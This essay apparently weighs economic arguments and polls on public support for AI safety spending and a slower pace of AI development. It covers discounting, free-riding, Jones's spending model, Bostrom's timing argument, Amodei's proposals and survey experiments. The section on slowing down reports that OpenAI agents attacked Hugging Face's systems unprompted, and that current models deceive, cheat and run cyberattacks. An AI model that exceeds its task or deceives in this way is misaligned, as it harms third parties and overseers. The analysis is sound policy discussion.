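# Why public support for AI safety investment with delayed benefits is weak

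## What the public is asked to pay for, and what counts as support

AI safety investment means spending money or effort, or accepting slower progress, now so that serious harm from artificial intelligence is less likely later. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist whose work Gilson (2026) describes for the university's business school, names two worst cases. In one, somebody uses AI to engineer a virus that could kill everyone. In the other, an AI system far more capable than people wipes them out, perhaps without malice. The costs of preventing such events show up in this year's budgets and prices, while the benefit is a lower chance of something that might have happened in ten years, or thirty, or never.

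Many other policies impose short-term costs on society and commit the resources to a long-term purpose. The political scientist Alan Jacobs (2004) calls them "policy investments" in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Timing*. Democracies make them routinely, but in very different amounts. By his figures, public spending on education in the late 1990s ranged from 3.5% of GDP in Japan to 6.5% in Norway, and South Korea was felling less than a tenth of each year's forest growth while Belgium and Finland felled almost three quarters of theirs. All these governments faced regular elections, so a delay between costs and benefits can't by itself prevent a policy from being adopted. Education is a fairly easy case, though, because parents benefit from schools immediately, whereas nobody can see a reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

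### What the money buys, and who pays

Some of the spending goes to research on how AI systems work and how to keep them doing what their developers intend. Some goes to testing, in which a developer or an outside evaluator checks before release whether a model would, for example, help a user make a weapon. Security means guarding the computers that hold a model so that thieves can't copy it. Public oversight means officials with the skill and legal power to read test results, inspect companies and enforce rules. Slower release means that a company holds back a finished model, or delays training the next one, while the other work catches up.

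People pay for AI safety in different ways. Taxpayers fund regulators and much public research. Companies initially pay for testing and security, and whether customers or shareholders ultimately pay depends on how far the company can raise its prices. A government can also tax the industry's inputs. Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spending the proceeds on safety research. Chip buyers would pay the tax first, and would probably pass some of the cost on to anyone who uses an AI product.

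Releasing AI more slowly delays or prevents some economic growth, but nobody is billed for it directly. A diagnostic tool might reach hospitals a year late, or a pay rise that depends on a productivity gain might be delayed. These losses are very clear to a company racing its rivals but mostly invisible to an ordinary survey respondent, which may make a slowdown one of the easier things to approve of.

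### Four measures of support

Public "support" for AI safety could mean any of four things, some of which require much more of the supporter than others.

The least demanding form of support is agreement. A pollster asks whether companies should have to test their models before release, and the respondent says yes. Economists call this a stated preference, and the respondent gives up nothing by expressing it. Ranking AI safety against hospitals, rents and crime is more demanding, because a person must put some of these issues below others. The weight people give an issue in such a ranking is its salience. A third form of support is willingness to pay, which is the most a person would give up, usually in money, to obtain a stated benefit. A survey can ask about this hypothetically, while a stricter test collects real money.

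Voting differs from other forms of support because a vote for a candidate covers all of the candidate's positions. Someone who favours strict AI rules may sensibly vote for a politician who opposes them but promises cheaper electricity. In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1957) argued that a government seeking votes must give more attention to people with an intense interest in a policy, since they are the most likely to vote on that policy alone. A large majority with mild views can therefore have less influence than a small group that will switch parties over the issue.

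Polls find large majorities in favor of AI safety rules, so any weakness in public support must lie in the priority people give the issue, their willingness to pay for it, or its influence on their votes. A person can score high on agreement and low on the other three measures without contradicting herself, because she can sincerely favor safety rules and still care more about several other issues.

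### Delay and doubt

The most obvious possible explanation for weak support is the delay. Discounting means counting a future benefit as worth less than the same benefit today. Under the standard method, a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B ÷ (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. At a 3% rate, $1,000 due in 30 years is worth about $412 today, and at 7% it is worth about $131.

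Both rates come from American government practice. Under its 2003 rules, the White House budget office (OMB) has federal agencies report a regulation's costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. The lower rate follows the return on long-term government debt after inflation, which the Council of Economic Advisers (2017) treated as a fair approximation of how an average saver trades money now against money later. The higher rate is an estimate of what capital earns, according to a journal article on the rules, *Circular A-4* (2025). In 2023 OMB switched to a central rate of 2%, at which the $1,000 would be worth about $552 today. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 rules (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025), and OMB made the change in February (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). So even the US government has not settled how much a 30-year wait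 should count.

Suppose the person who discounts at 3% also thinks the $1,000 has only an even chance of arriving. Their valuation falls from $412 to $206. Someone who has no doubts but discounts at about 5.4% would also value it at $206, so an observer who sees only the valuations can't tell the two people apart. A credible guarantee would double the first person's valuation but wouldn't change the second's, which is low only because of the delay. A study that attributes low valuations to either delay or doubt therefore has to hold the other constant.

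Doubt can also have a larger effect. To support AI safety investment, people have to trust that the harm was coming, that the measure would prevent it, and that whoever collects the money will keep spending it as promised. If someone gives each of these an independent 50% chance, $412 shrinks to about $51, well under the $131 that a fully confident person would arrive at with the 7% rate.

In real politics the two causes tend to occur together. Jacobs argues that everyone involved in long-term decisions faces "massive uncertainty", and he expects those decisions to depend more on how people manage that uncertainty than on who objectively stands to gain. If he is right, much of the public's apparent impatience is doubt that the benefits will come.

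Delay also denies a government credit for its investment, even from voters who don't discount future benefits. In the model Downs proposed, voters judge a government mainly on how they fared in the term just ending. A benefit that takes 30 years arrives after the next seven American presidential elections, so the government that raised the tax takes the blame at the first election and gets no credit at any of them.

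### Free-riding and the shared tax

A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good, which Olson (1965) defined in *The Logic of Collective Action* as a good that can't feasibly be withheld from the other members of a group if any member consumes it. For example, a laboratory can't make an engineered pandemic less likely only for its donors. People are therefore tempted to free-ride, enjoying the good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that if the supply of the good is inadequate, one person's payment won't make it adequate, and if it is adequate, that person gets the good without paying.

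An example with invented figures shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose 300 million people each pay $100 into a safety fund, for a total of $30 billion, and the fund cuts everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million per statistical life, the figure US agencies generally use, each person gets a risk reduction worth $10,000 for their $100.

If payments were voluntary, donating would not be worthwhile for an individual. One person's $100 is one part in 300 million of the fund, so it buys that person $10,000 ÷ 300 million, or about 0.003 cents, of safety. Voting for a tax that binds everyone is worthwhile, because the voter who gives up $100 knows that 300 million others will too. This can hold even if the benefit is delayed or unlikely. Discounted at 7% over a 30-year wait, the $10,000 is still worth about $1,314 today, and a voter who expected the benefit at once would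 come out ahead on average even if she gave the fund only a 2% chance of working.

Free-riding thus explains low donations much better than it explains opposition to a shared tax. It is the classic argument for taxes. Downs says the usual solution is for everyone to agree to coercion by a central agency, so that each person pays knowing that the others must too. Olson points out that no major state in modern history has been able to support itself through voluntary contributions, even when it could appeal to patriotism. Someone who votes against the safety tax needs a different reason. She may doubt that the fund will work, have a better use for $100, or distrust the people who would run it.

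Even for donations, the theory's prediction is a little too strong. Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", as Ostrom notes in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, but it implies zero contributions only from people who care about nobody else. In the illustration, one person's $100 buys about $10,000 of safety in total for other people, so a donor who gave strangers' safety 1% of the weight she gives her own would break even. Olson conceded that a group of altruists might act in its common interest but thought this possibility was usually of no practical importance, a claim that experiments can test.

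Free-riding returns between countries because no common tax binds them. How serious it is depends on what the money buys. If it buys research findings that make AI safer everywhere, a country of 300 million could pay the whole $30 billion alone and still gain a hundred times its outlay. A country of 3 million would need $10,000 from each inhabitant, exactly what the safety is worth to them, so it would do better to wait for the large country to pay. Olson (2008) calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small" in *collective action*, an economics dictionary entry, and reports it from military alliances and international organisations.

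A slowdown is in a worse position because if one country holds its companies back and another doesn't, the dangerous system may arrive anyway, and the first country will have slowed down for very little benefit. Jones thinks the AI laboratories face the same prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back. In Gilson's article, he says each laboratory reasons that whatever is going to happen will happen even if it slows down, and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it should stay in the race. A citizen who rejects a national slowdown on these grounds is doubting that it would work, not free-riding on anyone.

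### Who campaigns, and who stays uninformed

A tax that would benefit nearly everyone still needs someone to campaign for it, and the campaign is itself a public good. Olson made this point about firms that want a tariff. In an industry with many small firms, all of them may be convinced that they would profit from the higher price, but none has reason to fund the lobby, because each would get that price whether or not it contributed.

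Small groups organise more easily than large ones. In a group of two identical members, each gets half the benefit of anything it does for the group, while in a group of a million, each gets a millionth. Two large firms can also watch each other and strike a bargain, which a million people can't. Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson finds that those that last usually have what he calls selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has done his share. For example, a union makes membership a condition of the job, and a medical association offers its members journals, referrals and insurance. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed mostly have no such incentives and no organisation to represent them.

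Downs reached a similar result by comparing how people earn money with how they spend it. People earn their income from one or two sources but spend it on many things, so they fight hard over policies that affect their trade and hardly notice those that affect any single purchase. Producers therefore tend to beat consumers in a democracy, even though consumers outnumber them.

AI safety rules fit this pattern of concentrated costs and diffuse benefits fairly closely. A few developers would bear a large share of the cost of a testing requirement or a delayed release, so each has ample reason to hire lobbyists. The benefit is spread thinly across the whole population. The illustration values it at $10,000 a person, but nobody receives that money. Each person gets a one-in-a-thousand reduction in their chance of dying, which makes no difference to them in 999 cases out of 1,000. A citizen who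 campaigned for the rules would get back one 300-millionth of whatever she achieved for the country. This argument is about lobbying, so it can explain why a legislature passes weak rules while most of the public wants strong ones. It gives no reason to think that the public wants strong rules any less.

Downs's argument about information is more useful for explaining public opinion itself. A voter who studies an issue gains something only if the study changes her vote and her vote changes the result. The safety tax in the earlier example is worth $9,900 to her after she has paid it. If her ballot has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether the tax passes, her expected gain from getting her vote right is about a tenth of a cent. The evening she would spend reading a report on AI testing is worth far more to her than that. Downs concluded that it is rational for most citizens to stay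 uninformed, apart from what they pick up without effort through conversation, the newspaper at the barber's or the radio on the way to work. He allowed exceptions for people who enjoy politics, expect a very close election, or hope to sway other voters or the government.

The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objected, in Cato Unbound's *Ignorance, Yes. Rational, No* (2013), that the odds against casting a decisive vote can explain a person's behaviour only if the person knows about them. This is a good objection to one explanation of why people are ignorant, but people who have never worked out the odds may still know little about AI policy, because they think they know enough or because nothing has prompted them to ask. Either way, a respondent can agree with a safety rule in a poll without ever weighing it against its cost.

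## How economists and commentators weigh the cost of AI safety against its later benefit

The safety tax in the earlier example looked worthwhile, but its numbers were invented. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) tried to use realistic numbers to estimate what a well-informed society ought to spend. The paper doesn't measure public opinion, but it gives a benchmark for judging the public's reluctance, which would need no explanation if the right amount were close to zero.

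### From Covid to $100,000 a person

Jones compares the risk from advanced AI to the pandemic. Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate he puts at around 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least as large. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He suggests that it might be sensible to give up a similar share of GDP to reduce the risk from AI.

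Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. A bigger weakness of the comparison as a guide to public opinion is that people who stayed at home in April 2020 were protecting themselves that same week from an illness they could see around them. Covid is evidence that people will bear large costs to avoid dying, but not that they will do so years in advance.

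Jones's second argument uses the value of a statistical life, which is the value a government places on preventing one expected death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, roughly the American figure. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person (1% of $10 million), more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5% of GDP.

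This calculation assumes that the money removes the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, people should pay at most $500 a year. The amount worth paying therefore depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk, and Jones built a model that includes this.

### Jones's model

A typical American in the model divides her income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of the ten years there is a one-time chance that AI kills everyone, which Jones writes as

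δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here x is the amount each of N people spends, and δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, which Jones sets at 1%. φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. He sets it at one half, so no amount of spending can bring the risk below 0.5%. α is the effectiveness of spending, and he chooses its value by supposing that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%.

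People should keep spending until the last dollar costs them as much enjoyment now as they gain from a better chance of living on. From this condition Jones derives an approximate formula for the best share of GDP to spend:

s ≈ W − 1/(ξT)

W is the most a person would pay, in years of income, to remove all of the removable risk. ξ is the share of that risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, here a half, and T is the ten years. To find W, Jones values the remaining life of a 40-year-old at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. After ten years she has less life left, and he discounts its value by 1% a year, which lowers the value to about 120 years of consumption. Removing a 0.5% risk is then worth 0.5% × 120, or 0.6 years of income.

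The formula gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, or 40% of GDP. Jones points out that the approximation fails for a number this large. People who have already given up much of their consumption feel the loss of each further dollar more, and each further dollar removes less risk. Solving the model exactly gives an optimum of 15.8% of GDP a year. This falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. These figures leave out future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the optimum from 15.8% to 29.5%.

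Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also solved the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0% to 2%, for example, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the draws. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 33% doesn't mean that safety spending has a one-in-three chance of being wasted.

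### Does the result hold up?

These optima cost more than the risk reduction is worth. By Jones's own figures, a person would pay at most 0.6 years of income to remove all of the removable risk. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of income and removes only two thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to compare ten years' worth of risk reduction with one year's worth of cost.

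If people are charged for all ten years and his other baseline values stay the same, optimal spending falls to zero, because the first dollar would buy about 42 cents' worth of safety. With the same correction, optimal spending is also zero in every other case he tabulates that leaves out future people, and about 4.9% of GDP in the case that includes one future generation.

A purely selfish society could still have good reason to spend heavily, but only if the risk were larger, or the spending more effective, than the baseline assumes. At a risk of 5%, the lower of the two survey medians, the corrected optimum is about 8.3% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. So indifference to people not yet born can't by itself explain weak support. Someone who believed the risk was 5% and that spending could remove half of it ought to vote for a large safety budget to protect herself.

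In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the people of the far future, have also argued for far more spending. Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, and that democratic governments can't adopt such sacrifices as policy.

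In a rough comparison using the corrected model, impatience lowers optimal spending a good deal, but a fairly ordinary level of doubt about whether the money would work lowers it more. With a 5% risk, raising the yearly discount rate from 1% to 7% cuts optimal spending from 8.3% of GDP to about 1.9%. Halving the share of the risk that money can remove cuts it to about 0.6%, and reducing that share to a fifth of Jones's value cuts it to zero. If the risk is 0.1%, optimal spending is zero even in Jones's uncorrected model.

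The value of a statistical life is also open to question. Economists infer it largely from choices about small risks, such as accepting extra pay for a slightly more dangerous job. They can't extend it to ever larger risks, because hardly anyone could pay $10 million to escape certain death. Jones's exact solution partly allows for this, because giving up more becomes more painful as consumption falls. He reports that using a value of $5 million instead of $10 million would cut his 15.8% to 8.3%. The value could also be too low, because a person might pay more to prevent a catastrophe that would kill her children and everyone she knows than to prevent her own death in an accident.

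Scaling matters much less for a modest budget. In his August 2025 slides on the same work, Jones calls spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, "straightforward to justify." That is roughly $300 per American each year, or $3,000 over ten years. At $10 million a life, the money is well spent if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.03 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.97%. That reduction is fairly close in size to the job risks behind the $10 million figure.

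At Jones's baseline effectiveness, however, ten years of such spending would lower the risk by only about 0.011 points, which isn't enough to justify the cost, so "straightforward" is too strong. But his effectiveness figure is a guess, and the first $100 billion would presumably go to the most promising work. If that work were three times as effective as he assumes, the budget would pay for itself.

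### Actual spending and the chip tax

Jones told Gilson that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The most detailed recent count is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest that lists philanthropic funders with a best guess of each one's funding. Its entries total about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026.

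The $1.8 billion is about 0.006% of American GDP, or $5 per American. Jones's $100 billion is more than 50 times as much, and 1% of GDP (over $310 billion) is more than 170 times as much. The bulletin leaves out spending by governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. Even if these together spent ten times as much as the donors, the total would be about $20 billion.

It also leaves out the cost of moving more slowly. For example, OpenAI paused training on its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* (The Indian Express, 2026). A pause like that is a cost, but nobody records it as a grant. For comparison, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined $725 billion on AI in 2026, according to *Big tech's AI spending balloons to $725 billion this year* (The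 Decoder, 2026).

More money might not buy much more safety right away. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to give tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, and very few people who can find and vet projects for them. Recruiters have an obvious interest in making grantmakers sound scarce. If the post is right, though, a government that raised $100 billion tomorrow would struggle to spend it well, and citizens who doubt that a sudden safety budget would work have a point, at least about the first few years.

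Donors may also be helping to prepare for public spending. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the chief executive told Semafor that philanthropy can build technical expertise before the government is ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it trains. The $40 billion in the headline is his rough guess at yearly giving to all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public and their shareholders give quickly. Even that total is less than half of Jones's $100 billion.

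Jones's tax on AI chips would be a more direct source of public money. He justifies it by arguing that AI developers' actions greatly affect everyone else. A company that trains a dangerous model keeps the profit if things go well, while the whole population bears the risk. A tax would charge the company for part of that risk.

Jones raises the idea only as a question at the end of his paper and doesn't propose a rate. Raising $100 billion would take a levy of about 14% on the four companies' full $725 billion, or a higher rate if it covered only chips. The levy would apply equally to a chip that runs a hospital's diagnostic software and one that trains a dangerous model, so it is better suited to raising money than to steering developers away from particular risks.

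### The case against waiting

Most of the public argument in 2026 has been about time rather than money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most ambitious case for moving quickly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation, but she will die a little later without it. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

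Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people have 40 years left to live on average. Superintelligence might lead to medicine that holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching has a probability p of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below about 97%.

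The 97% limit depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. The calculation also treats a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years as slightly better than a certainty of living for 40, though very few people would take that gamble. Bostrom bases his main conclusions on more complicated models, some of which give less value to extra years of life for people who already have many.

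Lost economic growth makes a weaker case against waiting than lost medicine does. In earlier work that his slides summarise, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept if AI would otherwise raise growth to 10% a year. Under one standard assumption about how people value extra income, the answer was 33%. Under a second assumption, that extra income loses its value more quickly as people get richer, it fell to 2% or less. When he supposed that AI would also halve mortality rates, the answer under the second assumption rose to about 25%. More goods add little to the lives of people who are already rich, so they justify little risk of extinction, but a cure for cancer may be worth a considerable risk to somebody who would otherwise die of it.

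One argument for delay is that society could wait and still get AI's medical benefits later. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's earlier model to allow for a pause for safety work and for some growth without AI, and found that both weaken the case for accepting high risks. In Bostrom's timing models, which also allow for waiting, it is mostly best to launch as soon as possible when the starting risk is low. At higher risks, a delay is usually better, typically of less than ten years. He favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

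His figure of 170,000 deaths a day allows a rough estimate of how much a delay has to achieve. At that rate, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. Assuming that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from its first day strongly favors haste. Even then, a year's delay would save lives on average if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.76 percentage points. Most of the disagreement about timing is therefore about how much safer a year of work would make the launch.

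Bostrom also finds that impatience usually favours a later launch. A person who discounts the future cares less about the extra centuries that superintelligence might bring, but still cares almost as much about dying soon. At a 3% discount rate, the best choice in some cases of his model changes from launching immediately to waiting a little, and the wait gets longer in cases where waiting was already best. The effect can reverse if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. But people who think mainly about the next ten years have little selfish reason to risk those years for a much longer life.

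People can accept Bostrom's surgical analogy in full and still disagree about his conclusion. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" under present circumstances. At 58, he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom sets out to serve, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

### The case for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts much of what Bostrom says about the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father had died of an illness that became curable a few years later. But he still called for companies to improve their models more slowly.

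Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right about the timing, the benefit of slowing down would not be very delayed.

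Amodei's best argument is that developers could now make good use of extra time. He thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. He believes that with "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, researchers could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't estimate the reduction, but if a year's work cut a 5% risk to 4%, that one-point drop would exceed the 0.76-point threshold.

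Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the general aim and said his company would do the same.

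Rivalry with China is the strongest political objection to a slowdown, because the United States could lose its lead if it slowed down alone. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, by contrast, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, industry insiders told Mills (2026) that the race between companies and countries might be incompatible with safety.

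Amodei wants to slow AI development without giving up the American lead. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and protect American models from theft. A longer lead would give American companies more time to spend on safety, but export controls won't be enough if the necessary work takes longer than the lead lasts.

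By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling for legislation but still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that the risk isn't fixed and that careful developers can make it very small. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would require many years of slowdown. Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the race allowed.

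Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has agreed to try would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if companies kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown.

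If Amodei and Lifland are roughly right, the wait would do far less harm than opponents of a slowdown fear. By Bostrom's count of deaths, a two-month delay would have to lower the risk of everyone dying by only about 0.13 percentage points to be worthwhile. Neither Amodei nor Lifland has measured whether two months of extra safety work would achieve even that, and a voter would have to judge it with less information than either of them has.

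## Polls and a seven-country experiment that set AI safety against speed

Most Americans say they would put AI safety ahead of speed. In 2025, Gallup surveyed a nationally representative sample of adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on keeping America ahead in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to keep safety and data-security rules for AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

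The poll's sponsor worries about American competitiveness and had no obvious reason to look for this result, but the wording probably helped to produce it. Gallup asked about maintaining rules, so the other option meant removing protections, which people may dislike even if they don't want new ones. The answer also combined safety with data security, so the 80% would include both people who fear a stolen bank password and people who fear an engineered pandemic. Gallup didn't ask which rules they had in mind.

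In September 2026, the month Amodei called for a slower pace, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked adults a simpler question, whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About three quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Eight in ten adults also want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, according to the center's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). The 64% measures unease more than support for any policy, because a person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose every law that would slow it down.

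The most lopsided result comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for caution in AI development, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Given a choice between mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% no regulation.

The institute recruited its respondents from online opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys. Its stated margin of error of 4.2 points covers chance variation, but not any differences between people who join such panels and people who don't. The institute weighted the sample by age, education, past vote and other characteristics, and says that YouGov got similar answers when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026)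 also reports a majority, with 68% of a nationally representative sample of 1,320 adult citizens, interviewed in June and July, saying the government had done too little to regulate AI. The opt-in panel may have inflated the institute's majority somewhat, but it is very unlikely to be the only reason the institute found one.

### How much depends on the alternative

One question in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) sets regulation against an unappealing alternative. Respondents choose between requiring companies to build in guardrails against extreme risks, such as bioweapons and AI that evades human control, and "no regulation", which leaves all responsibility for illegal activity with the people who use AI. The institute says its central questions present regulation with the counterargument, but this one mentions no drawback of regulating.

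The institute also tested other pairings. Mandatory standards beat a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and the same ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. These answers are consistent with a ranking of standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. But support for the ban was either 21% or 63%, depending on the alternative, so a pollster who published only the last pairing could truthfully report that nearly two thirds of voters favored a ban.

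Voters' views on local data centres shifted in a similar way. When the alternative was a data centre with no rules specific to AI, 57% of voters chose to have no data centre. When the alternative came with AI guardrails, that share fell by a third, to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centre. Some of those who switched may have wanted worker retraining rather than AI safety, because the guardrails included job protections as well as transparency rules.

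The guardrails didn't persuade everyone either. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures are far too high to come from the question that offered a ban. They match the question where the only alternative was a data centre without rules, which 6% chose, while more than 70% chose the regulated one. Most of these respondents preferred a regulated data centre to an unregulated one, which doesn't show that they would agree to live near either.

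According to a heading in the AI Policy Institute's report, every oversight measure tested also "clears 65%" among Republicans, but the report's results show 61% of Republicans supporting government-led safety standards and 49% supporting shared international ones. The institute uses its polls to press for federal oversight, as it did in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*, where respondents in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails to no regulation by 81% to 6%. The full wording it publishes is a better guide to public opinion than its headlines.

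### An experiment with 14,239 people

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tried to separate the appeal of safety from that of a policy's other features. The survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults for them in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of seven countries: Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random.

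Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had three features:

- **Purpose:** to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- **Author:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and then rated both on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Before each set of three pairs, they read a short introduction that gave AI's benefits and risks about equal space. The workplace introduction mentioned productivity and economic growth as benefits and lost jobs as a risk. Because the proposals' features varied at random, any difference in how often respondents chose safety proposals and innovation proposals must come from the proposals' purpose or from chance.

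Proposals for safety won about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44%, a gap of roughly 12 percentage points. The other two features mattered much less. Respondents preferred government authorities to technology firms, and international rules to national ones, by about three points each. Across the three areas, the safety gap ranged only from just under 12 points for policing to just under 14 for warfare.

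The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so that preference couldn't affect the choice. To reach 56% overall, safety proposals must have won about 61% of the pairs in which the purposes differed (0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × 61% ≈ 56%). The same calculation gives about 65% for the American respondents.

That is still far below Gallup's result, in which nearly 90% of Americans with an opinion put the rules ahead of speed. A likely reason is that innovation was a more attractive alternative in the experiment. Gallup's respondents had to give up some safety rules to get faster development, whereas both proposals in the experiment were regulations, so people could choose innovation without voting to remove any protection.

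Careless answers explain little of the difference. Lundgren and Tallberg included a demanding attention check, which told respondents to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". About 39% of respondents failed it, but excluding them made the estimated preferences only slightly stronger.

Many of these preferences seem weak, though. The proposal shown first won 55.8% of the time, so appearing first helped a proposal almost as much as being about safety did. The order was random, so this didn't distort the main result. A safety purpose also raised a proposal's rating by only about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, and innovation proposals still scored above the midpoint on average. Most people liked both aims and leaned towards safety when they had to choose.

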